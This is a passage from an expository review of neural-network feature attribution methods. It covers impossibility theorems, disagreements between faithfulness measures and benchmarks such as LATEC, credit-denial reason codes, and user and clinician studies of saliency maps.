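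| Occlusion | Masks that single out one feature at a time | The output of f |
| LIME | Random masks, weighted by an exponential function | The output of f |
| KernelSHAP | Random masks, weighted so that the result is the Shapley values | The output of f |

This explains why, in the COMPAS results, the input gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and input × gradient agreed well with integrated gradients, while pairs that crossed these two groups disagreed more. Han and colleagues exclude Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT from this account because these methods do not fit a simpler function in this way.

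Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any function of the simple kind can have over all inputs. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d.

The three-feature model shows why. At (1, 1, 1), the gradient corresponds to the linear function 1 + 0.1·x3. This function matches the model exactly as long as x1 + x2 is at least 1, but at (0, 0, 0) it predicts 1 and the true score is 0. Integrated gradients corresponds to 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.1·x3, which matches the model at both (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0). When only x1 is set to zero, it predicts 0.6, but the true score is 1.1.

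If every feature can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, every linear function has an error of at least 0.25 somewhere. Consider the four inputs where x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1 and x3 is fixed. The sum of the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1), minus the sum for (1, 0) and (0, 1), is 0 for any linear function but −1 for the model. The sizes of the four errors must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one error is 0.25 or more. The function 0.25 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.1·x3 achieves this limit.

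Even with the theorem, one method can still be better than another for a given purpose. The proof builds the bad neighbourhood around an input on which the explanation fails, and nobody may care about that input. The best explanation therefore depends on first choosing a neighbourhood and a loss. Within this framework, it is then the explanation that minimises that loss.

Han and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for choosing a method: if the network is a function of the simple kind, the method should recover it. This can catch misreadings. For the linear score 2·x1 at x1 = 3, the gradient returns the weight, 2, while occlusion with a baseline of zero returns 6, the weight times the input. But the requirement only applies to networks that are already simple, so it cannot be used to decide which method best describes a more complex one.

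### What a complete method cannot reveal

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete, meaning that their attributions add up to the change from the baseline output. They are also linear in the sense that, if the network is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that methods with these two properties can be no better than guessing when used to predict how the output responds to a change in a feature.

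The core of the problem is visible with one feature. Take an input of x = 2, a baseline of 0 and two small ReLU networks:

f₁(x) = ReLU(x − 1)

f₂(x) = 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 1)

f₁ and f₂ are both 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But raising x from 2 to 2.1 raises f₁ to 1.1 and lowers f₂ to 0.9, so a user can't infer from a positive attribution whether raising the feature would raise the output. For linear methods, the example extends to larger networks, because adding the same functions of other features to f₁ and f₂ leaves this attribution at 1.

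Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a statistical test. Suppose the user wants to know whether a network belongs to group A, in which raising the feature raises the output near x, or group B, in which it lowers the output. They score any rule for reading the map by its worst case in each group:

Specificity = lowest probability of answering A for a network in A

Sensitivity = lowest probability of answering B for a network in B

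If a network in A and a network in B have identical maps, any rule based on the maps has to treat them alike, so its specificity and sensitivity cannot add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin gives the same total, with 0.5 on each. The theorem proves that such pairs exist if the baseline gives some weight to values of the feature outside the neighbourhood of interest and the possible networks include enough piecewise linear functions. A black baseline usually satisfies the first assumption, and ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second.

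An attribution of zero is just as ambiguous, since a function can return to its baseline value and still be steep at the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The values alone don't justify that conclusion.

Users still have several options despite the theorem. If the user knows that the network is linear, most methods identify it correctly. In the example, an attribution of 1 over a distance of 2 would then mean a slope of 0.5. For infinitesimal changes, the input gradient gives the right answer, +1 for f₁ and −1 for f₂. For larger changes, the user can run the network on many altered inputs and look at the results, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend once the question is clear.

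The theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often trained networks mislead users in this way. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in a theoretical analysis of polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets. Still, the theorem is no reason to avoid using integrated gradients or Shapley values to divide up the difference from a baseline, which both methods do by design.

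*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) addresses the related question of how much a user learns about the network from an explanation, beyond what the prediction already shows. Common explanations turn out to be uninformative if the user assumes little or nothing about the network, but they become informative if the user can assume that it is simple or robust.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents an impossibility result even for very simple functions, those with a single group of correlated features, and proposes assigning attributions to groups of features instead. In the three-feature model, treating x1 and x2 as one group gives an attribution of 1.0 to the group and 0.1 to x3. These two numbers correctly predict how the output changes when the group, x3 or both are set to zero, but not when only x1 is.

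### Equal scores, different explanations

A test of quality sometimes finds no difference between methods whose maps conflict. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) studied neural networks that plan delivery routes by choosing one customer at a time. Afifi applied the input gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT to each choice, disturbed the customer with the highest attribution and recorded how often the network then chose differently. Averaged over six networks, the three methods' rates were within 0.02 of each other.

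Yet the methods emphasised different kinds of information. For the attention-based networks, the gradient put about 60% of its attribution on vehicle capacity and customer demand. Integrated gradients put over 40% on delivery time windows. DeepLIFT gave its largest share to the current state of the route, such as the remaining capacity.

Afifi describes the three methods as equally faithful. The test supports this only for the choice of customers. Disturbing a customer changes its location, demand and time window together, so the test cannot show which of these mattered. A dispatcher who wants to know whether time windows drive the decisions would need a test that alters only the time windows.

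In *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026) found a similar case with networks that make predictions from databases. They scored the importance of whole columns across many predictions rather than for a single one. On a task of predicting severe adverse events in clinical trials, KernelSHAP and a method that learns a mask had a similarity of 0.68 for the top 20% of columns, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no columns in common. But keeping or removing one method's top columns affected the predictions almost as much as doing the same with the other's. Different sets of columns can carry much the same information, so both rankings may be adequate for finding a sufficient set, though a reader might mistake either one for the only list of important columns.

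Methods also agreed more on tasks where the network predicted a number than on classification tasks. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues do not establish why. For classification they measured changes in probability, so saturation may have contributed.

### One formula can rank two methods in opposite orders

Infidelity, the measure by Yeh and colleagues, is computed by subtracting amounts from the input features and averaging the squared difference between the actual fall in output and the fall predicted from the attribution map, so lower is better. The predicted fall is the sum of each attribution times the amount subtracted from its feature. For the three-feature model at (1, 1, 1), the gradient map is (0, 0, 0.1) and the integrated gradients map is (0.5, 0.5, 0.1).

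Suppose the tester lowers every feature by 0.1. The score falls by 0.01, from 1.1 to 1.09. The gradient predicts exactly that, so its squared error is 0. Integrated gradients predicts a fall of 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.11, so its squared error is 0.01.

Now suppose the tester removes all three features. The score falls by 1.1. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.1, for a squared error of 1, while integrated gradients predicts 1.1, for an error of 0.

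| Amount subtracted from every feature | Actual fall | Gradient's error | Integrated gradients' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |

The ranking changes when the amount reaches two thirds. If the tester draws the amount at random between 0 and 1, the average error is 0.167 for the gradient and 0.083 for integrated gradients. A results table would list these averages as each method's "infidelity", and a reader could easily conclude that integrated gradients is better in general, when its lower score mostly reflects how often the tester made large changes.

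### How much the measures disagree in practice

The largest comparison so far is LATEC, a benchmark from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024). It covers 17 methods and 20 quality measures (11 of faithfulness, six of stability and three of complexity). Klein and colleagues used two-dimensional images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds (sets of points that describe a 3D shape), with three datasets and three networks for each type of data. They tested 7,560 combinations, scoring each on 50 inputs.

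The next table gives the faithfulness ranks on images for eight of the methods, where 1 is the best rank and 17 the worst. Expected gradients is a form of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, and DeepLIFT SHAP combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values.

| Method | Mean rank on 11 measures | Deletion | Insertion | ROAD | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
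| Expected gradients | 5.9 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 11 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.5 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 7.6 | 8 | 10 | 17 | 3 |
| Score-CAM | 7.9 | 13 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.0 | 12 | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Occlusion | 9.3 | 15 | 12 | 8 | 14 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 17 | 17 | 10 | 16 |

Integrated gradients ranks first by deletion and twelfth by ROAD. Score-CAM and Grad-CAM rank low by deletion and high by ROAD, which fits the finding by Song and colleagues that smooth maps score better on ROAD.

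For each method, Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks from different measures varied less than random ranks would. For faithfulness measures, the ranks of expected gradients varied less than random in every combination of image dataset and network, while those of occlusion never did. On average, attribution methods passed the test in 44% of combinations. With only 11 ranks, the test has limited power, so the other 56% do not prove that the ranks were random.

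The measures disagree partly because some of them work much like particular methods. Occlusion, which covers patches of the image, ranked third on a measure that also disturbs whole regions, but between 12th and 16th on measures that change the image pixel by pixel. Measures with similar procedures also tended to agree. ROAD, which was designed to correct a fault in deletion tests, correlated negatively with those tests.

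The average rank is hard to interpret because several of the 11 measures remove or restore pixels step by step, which gives that procedure more weight than the others. A researcher who included fewer of these measures could find that a different method ranks first, without any new evidence about the methods.

The results also depend on each method's settings. LATEC ran LIME and KernelSHAP with only 10 random masks per explanation, on patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches, far too many to separate their effects with 10 masks. The two methods' poor ranks on images may reflect this setting more than the methods themselves. Krishna and colleagues, by contrast, increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing, or used far more samples than earlier work had recommended.

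Klein and colleagues recommend expected gradients as a first choice because it ranked well for both faithfulness and stability, but it came last of 17 methods for complexity on images. The three complexity measures agreed almost perfectly, but measures can agree because they share a flaw. Klein and colleagues doubt these three because they all treat each pixel separately, and so rate Grad-CAM's compact regions as more complex than scattered pixels.

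### Testing the measures themselves

When a score's true value can't be observed, the score can still be tested for consistency. Psychologists developed reliability tests for this problem in questionnaires, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett and colleagues, 2020) applied such tests to measures of attribution maps. Tomsett and colleagues found that the measures do not all capture the same notion of fidelity, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026).

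MetaQuantus, a framework that Hedström and colleagues published in 2023, evaluates quality measures on the principle that results should survive small disturbances but not large ones. Their later scores for randomisation tests use the same idea.

Such tests can identify a measure that is too noisy to use, but, as Shanklin and colleagues point out, they cannot show that a reliable measure is relevant to the user's question. For example, infidelity on the three-feature model has no noise when the tester fixes the change in advance, but it still ranks the gradient first for small changes and last for large ones.

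### Three choices in a faithfulness measure

Shanklin and colleagues argue that most disagreement between faithfulness measures comes from a question that the word "faithful" leaves open. A map is just a list of numbers, and a reader can take it to mean several things about the network. They write a faithfulness score as

Faithfulness = A_ω [ℓ(ω)]

which contains three choices. The *comparison* ω is an altered input, together with a rule for how often to use each one. The *assessment* ℓ determines what response from the network counts in the map's favour. The *aggregation* A combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging or by computing a correlation.

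They reconstruct eight existing measures in this form and sort them by the claim that each one tests:

| Claim about the network | Examples of measures | What counts in the map's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence: the attributions predict or track changes in the score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation | Predicted and actual changes match |
| Dependence: disturbing the marked features changes the score | Comprehensiveness, pixel flipping curves | A large change |
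| Retained support: the marked features keep the score high, or disturbing the others leaves it unchanged | Sufficiency, insertion | A high score or a small change |

The choice of comparison alone can have a large effect on a measure's result. For example, faithfulness correlation, from *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, removes sets of features of a fixed size and correlates the falls in the score with the sums of the removed features' attributions. For the three-feature model at (1, 1, 1), removing one feature at a time gives falls of 0, 0 and 0.1. The correlation is 1 for the gradient map (0, 0, 0.1) and −1 for the integrated gradients map (0.5, 0.5, 0.1).

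When the tester removes two inputs at a time, the fall is 1.0 for x1 and x2 together and 0.1 for each of the other pairs. The attributions from integrated gradients add up to 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6 for these pairs, so their correlation with the falls is 1. The gradient's attributions add up to 0, 0.1 and 0.1, so their correlation is −1. When the tester removed one input at a time, the two methods had the opposite scores.

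Shanklin and colleagues constructed a case in which which map scores best depends on the claim being tested. Their score function has four features and equals 20 at the input. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Infidelity uses these four removals, while the other two measures use each map's top two features.

| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
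|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

For the same function and input, each map is best on one measure. The framework covers only tests that change the input, so it leaves out retraining tests such as ROAR.

### Giving reasons for refusing a loan

The purpose of an attribution can settle some of these choices. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rules requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to find these reasons when a machine learning model produces the score. Their method groups related features into factors and uses Shapley values to divide among them the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference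 profile. The lender's notice then lists the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues examined two choices in this procedure. One is the reference profile, which they argue should be close to the approval threshold because the notice explains why the application failed. One of the regulators' examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's researchers allowed for such a reference, but their illustration used a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction on every feature. With a reference that strong, the notice could list a factor on which the applicant already meets the standard.

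Interactions are harder to treat. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments raise them by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. Shapley values give 2 to each interacting factor, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

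Ranking factors by their individual effects is not a full solution either:

| Factors corrected together | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Missed payments and inquiries (the largest Shapley values) | 5.5 |
| Credit history and credit use (the largest individual effects) | 4 |
| Credit use and missed payments | 7 |

Neither ranking selects the pair that would help the applicant most. Measuring effects individually can also miss a factor altogether. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is poor, and both are poor, correcting only one does not remove the penalty, just as removing x1 alone does not lower the score in the three-feature model.

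Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law does not settle whether to divide a joint effect or point out the most consequential problem. The purpose of the notice can narrow the choice further than they do. To show the applicant which two corrections would help most, the lender should compare pairs of factors directly. Shapley values remain a reasonable choice if the aim is to report how much each factor contributed to the refusal.

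### Different claims or measurement error?

If measures disagree because they test different claims, a user should choose the claim that matters and ignore measures of the others. If they are instead poor measurements of the same thing, the user should look for a better measure or combine several. Shanklin and colleagues favour the first explanation but accept that measurement error also occurs.

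The small worked cases support this view. Rankings reverse even in the three-feature and four-feature examples, where every number is exact and there is no sampling and no unrealistic inputs. Fake-CAM, the map that keeps everything except one corner pixel, also fits this view. The pixels it keeps are enough to preserve the network's confidence, but that fact is almost uninformative, and other measures penalise the map because they test something else.

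Their argument against measurement error is weaker, because an exact definition does not show whether a quantity is a target in its own right or an imperfect sign of something else. They argue that because their framework reproduces each measure exactly, the measures must differ in what they define rather than in how well they compute it. But the height of mercury in a tube and the resistance of a wire are also different quantities with exact definitions, and both are used to measure temperature.

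Some disagreements are also hard to explain as differences in what is being claimed. In the deletion tests by Blücher and colleagues, integrated gradients ranked first when content from other photographs replaced the removed pixels, but last when a diffusion model filled them in. Both tests concern whether the network relied on the removed pixels, which is what users generally want to know, and at least one of the tests gives them a distorted answer. Each replacement could be said to test a separate claim, but few users want to know specifically what happens when a piece of another photograph covers part of theirs. Shanklin and colleagues concede that the choice of replacement may be either part of the claim or a source of distortion.

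Error is clearer in the methods themselves. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues estimated Shapley values with KernelSHAP and by sampling random orders of the columns. On several tasks the two methods ranked the columns differently, even after both sets of estimates appeared to have settled. The researchers attribute this to the different estimation procedures. Since both procedures estimate the same values, either at least one set of estimates was still inaccurate, or the columns were so nearly tied that tiny errors changed their order.

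LATEC's results suggest that random error is not the main cause of disagreement between measures. The methods' average ranks varied little between datasets of the same type, and the spread of ranks across measures was similar for all the networks and datasets tested. Random error would also be unlikely to favour occlusion specifically on region-based measures. But these results don't show whether the measures disagree because they test different claims or because some have systematic errors, since a measure that always rewards smooth maps would also produce stable rankings.

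The view that measures test different claims therefore explains conflicts *between* dependence, correspondence and retained support better than conflicts *within* one of them. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank different maps highest and both be right. But if two deletion tests of the same network rank different maps highest only because one fills the deleted regions with black and the other with blur, the user has reason to doubt both tests until it is clear which fill is closer to the change they want to study.

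## Do better-scoring explanations help people?

Explanations with better scores do not reliably help people more. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods using seven mathematical measures and a study with 166 people. Guided backpropagation scored best on most measures, but people estimated the network's accuracy best with Grad-CAM. They trusted all three methods about equally.

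Some user studies measure which explanation people prefer or how much they trust it, some measure whether people can predict what the network will do, and others measure whether people get better at a task such as catching the network's errors. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

### Preference and trust

In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues showed 455 people pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which was better. One method displayed the most similar training examples instead of an attribution map. For images, people chose it in 89.6% of the comparisons that included it, while Grad-CAM++ won 50.8% of its comparisons and SHAP 33.7%. For tweets, LIME came first with 70.4%, and similar examples won 43.7%.

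Jeyakumar and colleagues warn that these results do not mean any method is inherently superior. People may dislike a map that marks the sky around an aeroplane even if the network relied on the sky, so they may prefer a plausible map to a faithful one. *AttributionLab* calls it confirmation bias to trust a method because it marks the expected object.

Distrust is just as hard to interpret. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists complained that the maps were too broad and marked the wrong places. Five fully distrusted the network and the other two leaned towards distrust. Their complaints show that the maps did not match the anatomy they had in mind, but the network may still have used the regions the maps marked.

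Researchers still rely on such ratings. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether each map gave enough information, whether it made them trust the classification, and which map was easiest to understand. An inaccurate map could score highest on all three questions.

### Predicting what the network will do

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested understanding more directly by training 1,150 online participants to predict a classifier's labels, whether or not those labels were correct. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new images. Most groups also saw attribution maps during training, but nobody saw them during the test. Otherwise, a method that coloured its maps by predicted class would get a perfect score without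 teaching participants anything about the classifier.

The score for a method is

Utility = accuracy of people trained with the maps / accuracy of people trained without them

so a value above 1 means that the maps helped. One control group saw maps of the eye-catching parts of each image, computed without the classifier. In the table, an asterisk marks a significant improvement over training without maps.

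| Maps shown in training | Husky or wolf | Two plant families | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Input gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Input × gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow, and Grad-CAM helped people notice this. People trained with Grad-CAM maps predicted the classifier's labels correctly 82% of the time on average, compared with 62% for people trained without maps. The input gradient was one of the least useful methods for the huskies but tied for most useful for the leaves. No method helped with the foxes, which the network often confused.

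Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed on foxes because they show where the network's evidence is in the image but not what that evidence is. A map that marks a fox's ears does not show whether their shape, size or colour matters. In support, they found that maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked alike. But the study covers only three pairs of classes, which also differ in other ways.

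They also compared Utility with scores on the deletion test. Good deletion scores did not predict which maps would help, and some of the least useful methods scored among the best. This could mean that faithful maps are often hard to use, or that deletion is a poor measure of faithfulness. The comparison can't distinguish between these possibilities, but the distortions in deletion tests make the second plausible.

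### Catching the network's mistakes

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 laypeople to decide whether a network's label for a photograph was right. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. Some groups also saw a heat map or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. One of the heat maps came from a program that marks the most conspicuous object in a photograph without using the classifier.

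| Shown in addition to the confidence | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation (searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score) | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Map of the most conspicuous object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Grad-CAM was not significantly better than the map that ignored the classifier. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either extremal perturbation or the similar images than with the confidence alone.

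These figures come from an unusually hard test. The network had mislabelled two thirds of the images, and half of those had been deliberately altered to fool it, so Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for ordinary photographs in their natural proportions. They compared people's accuracy with that of a simple rule that accepts a label whenever the network's confidence is above a threshold. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.79% of the time, people who saw only the confidence 84.79%, and people with heat maps up to 88.77%. On dog breeds, the rule was right 81.14% of the time. Although confidence cannot rank explanation methods, it was a better guide to the network's errors on dog breeds than the judgments of people with heat maps. Only the group shown similar images did better than the rule, at 82.88%.

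Maps that located the object better did not help much either. The correlation between localisation scores and correct decisions was never above 0.22.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied the same problem with 950 people, 50 for each combination of method and task. In one task, participants saw a single prediction about a bird, along with a Grad-CAM map, and judged whether the prediction was right. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions but also 67.2% of the wrong ones. With equal numbers of each, their judgements would be right only 52.6% of the time.

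In another task, participants saw maps for four possible species, with the species names hidden, and tried to pick the correct one. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network had been right and 26.4% of the time when it had been wrong, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing. But when asked which species the network had chosen in the cases it got wrong, they were right 53.6% of the time.

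People therefore learned something from the maps about what the network had predicted, but almost nothing about whether the prediction was wrong. A faithful map of a wrong prediction shows the network's evidence for the wrong class, which can look convincing. So a map may be faithful even if people fail to catch errors with it.

Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues still wanted explanations. They said they would choose a network without explanations only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate than one with them, depending on the stakes.

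### Trust, ability and mathematical scores in one study

Kares and colleagues combined all these kinds of evaluation in one experiment. Their participants had degrees in information or communication technology, and each saw maps from only one method: LIME, Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants looked at three photographs and the map for each. They then estimated how often a ResNet50 classifies that class correctly and predicted which of six more photographs it would get right. Afterwards they rated their satisfaction and trust in questionnaires, on a scale from 1 to 5.

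| Average result | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

None of the differences in satisfaction or trust was significant, but the confidence intervals include differences of up to about 0.4 points between Grad-CAM and the other methods. The planned sample of 174 was also too small to give the intended 80% power to detect a fairly small effect (Cohen's f of 0.175). The standard calculation for three groups gives more than 300 participants.

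Accuracy estimates were 2.2 points closer with Grad-CAM than with guided backpropagation (confidence interval 0.2 to 4.2) and 3.2 points closer than with LIME (1.3 to 5.1). For single photographs, Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME but not significantly better than guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation and LIME did not differ significantly on either task, with a standardised difference (Cohen's d) of 0.2 on both.

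These advantages are small. The experiment also had no group without maps, so it cannot show that any of the methods helped. ResNet50 labels about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly. If the six photographs were a typical sample, a participant who always answered "correct" would have made fewer mistakes than any of the three groups.

The display may also have favoured Grad-CAM. Its maps lay over a clearly visible photograph and LIME's over a faint one, while guided backpropagation's maps had no photograph behind them. All groups saw the original photograph above the map, but only the Grad-CAM group could see at a glance which parts of the photograph the map marked.

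### Which scores went with better judgements?

For each method, Kares and colleagues also tested whether people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps had better scores. The next table lists the significant results. Monotonicity is the correlation between the map's values and the class probability as pixels return to the image.

| Measure | Method with the best score | Better scores went with better estimates | Better scores went with worse estimates |
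|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Grad-CAM | None | LIME |
| Deletion | Guided backpropagation | Guided backpropagation, LIME | None |
| Monotonicity | Guided backpropagation | None | Guided backpropagation |
| Average sensitivity | LIME | None | Grad-CAM, LIME |
| Entropy | Guided backpropagation | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
| Sparseness | Grad-CAM | None | Guided backpropagation, LIME |
| Localisation | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation | None |

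Kares and colleagues call the associations in the last column counterintuitive, but the two for sparseness probably look that way only because they read the measure backwards. They treat a low value as a sign of a concise map, but Quantus, the software they used, calculates sparseness as the Gini index, for which a *high* value means a sparser map. Their results fit this, since guided backpropagation has the highest sparseness and the lowest entropy, and Grad-CAM has the reverse. With the direction corrected, guided backpropagation scores best on five of the seven measures instead of four, and both sparseness associations are in the expected direction.

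The result for sensitivity is harder to explain. People made better estimates when the maps changed *more* under small changes to the image. Kares and colleagues suggest that sensitive maps let people see how a map reacts to tiny changes, but participants never saw maps of slightly altered photographs.

Chance may be a better explanation, because each association rests on only 12 classes. The analysis accounted for differences in skill between participants, but not for differences in difficulty between classes. If one hard class happened to have stable maps, every participant's error on it would count as further evidence that stable maps make people perform worse. The associations in the expected direction have the same weakness, so the apparent success of deletion and localisation needs to be replicated with many more classes.

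Kares and colleagues conclude that these measures cannot replace user studies. They also suggest guided backpropagation for audits and safety-critical uses, where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. I would be even more cautious, because guided backpropagation failed the original randomisation test and came last of 17 methods on ROAD in the LATEC benchmark.

### Experiments with clinicians

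Clinicians, rather than software graduates or online volunteers, will use maps in a hospital. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Explanations had a positive effect on trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it, and on decisions in 23 of the 34 that measured decisions. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by checking whether clinicians would accept wrong predictions, and two of those found a benefit. In one of the other four, clinicians went along with the network in 86% of the cases it had deliberately been made to get wrong.

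The count for decisions overstates the benefit of explanations, because some of that benefit came from the predictions. In one study that the review counts as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with the network's predictions. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised this to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. In another study, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps during real work and did not change their diagnoses. The review rates 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, often because they involved fewer than ten clinicians.

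Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, separated the two effects in the same way. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days on their own, 15.7 days with the network's predictions and 14.3 days with explanations as well. The improvement from adding explanations was not significant, and four of the ten did worse with explanations than with predictions alone. The clinicians' confidence in their estimates rose slightly, but their trust in the network did not.

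The network in this study has built-in explanations that compare parts of the scan with parts of training scans, so the result does not directly concern post hoc methods. It does offer some support for asking people whether explanations help them. Clinicians who said the explanations helped them tended to improve more, with a correlation of −0.74 between perceived helpfulness and the change in error, but this is weak evidence because the study had only ten people.

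*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested an interactive system with 16 clinicians, and their confidence also rose without a significant gain in accuracy. But some experts do benefit from explanations of single predictions. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with ones based on prototypes. Nguyen and colleagues found roughly the opposite on ImageNet, where examples worked better than heat maps, so the best format seems to depend on the task and the user.

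### Is usefulness the final test?

Colin and colleagues argue that explanation methods are meant to help users understand their models, so researchers should test whether they do. Nicolson and colleagues call measuring how real people perform on real tasks the gold standard. A map with excellent scores has little practical value if nobody can use it, and the mathematical measures cannot show that some clinicians do worse with an explanation than without one.

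The opposing argument is that a map's usefulness cannot show that it is faithful, because an inaccurate map can help people too. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, people who saw the map of the most conspicuous object tended to reject the network's labels more often than other users did. This made them good at catching its mistakes, although the map contained no information about the network.

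I think both arguments are right, but about different uses. If a clinic only wants fewer wrong diagnoses, a good trial with its own doctors is the best evidence, and it would justify using even a map that misstates what the network uses, as long as the trial's conditions hold. But the clinic couldn't rely on such a map to find out whether the network uses a hospital's stamp in the corner of the X-ray, however much the map improves diagnoses.

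Predicting the network's behaviour comes closest to connecting the two. People who learn a rule from maps and then correctly predict the network's labels for new images have probably learned something true about it. But their rule may predict the labels without being the one the network uses. If snow and wolves nearly always appear together, someone who believes the network recognises wolves will make the same predictions as someone who knows it recognises snow. Colin and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing husky and wolf images so that the network had mislabelled half of them.

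Few studies test both faithfulness and usefulness. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical networks with built-in explanations, proposes five levels of evaluation, including separate ones for whether an explanation is faithful, makes clinical sense and improves clinicians' decisions. None of the studies it surveyed covered all five.

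## What if several networks are correct and their explanations differ?

Several networks may label the same input correctly but rely on different evidence, so their attribution maps may differ and all be accurate. If a hospital is choosing between two products, each with its own network and explanation method, the maps could differ because of the networks, the methods or both.

### Equally accurate networks can use different evidence

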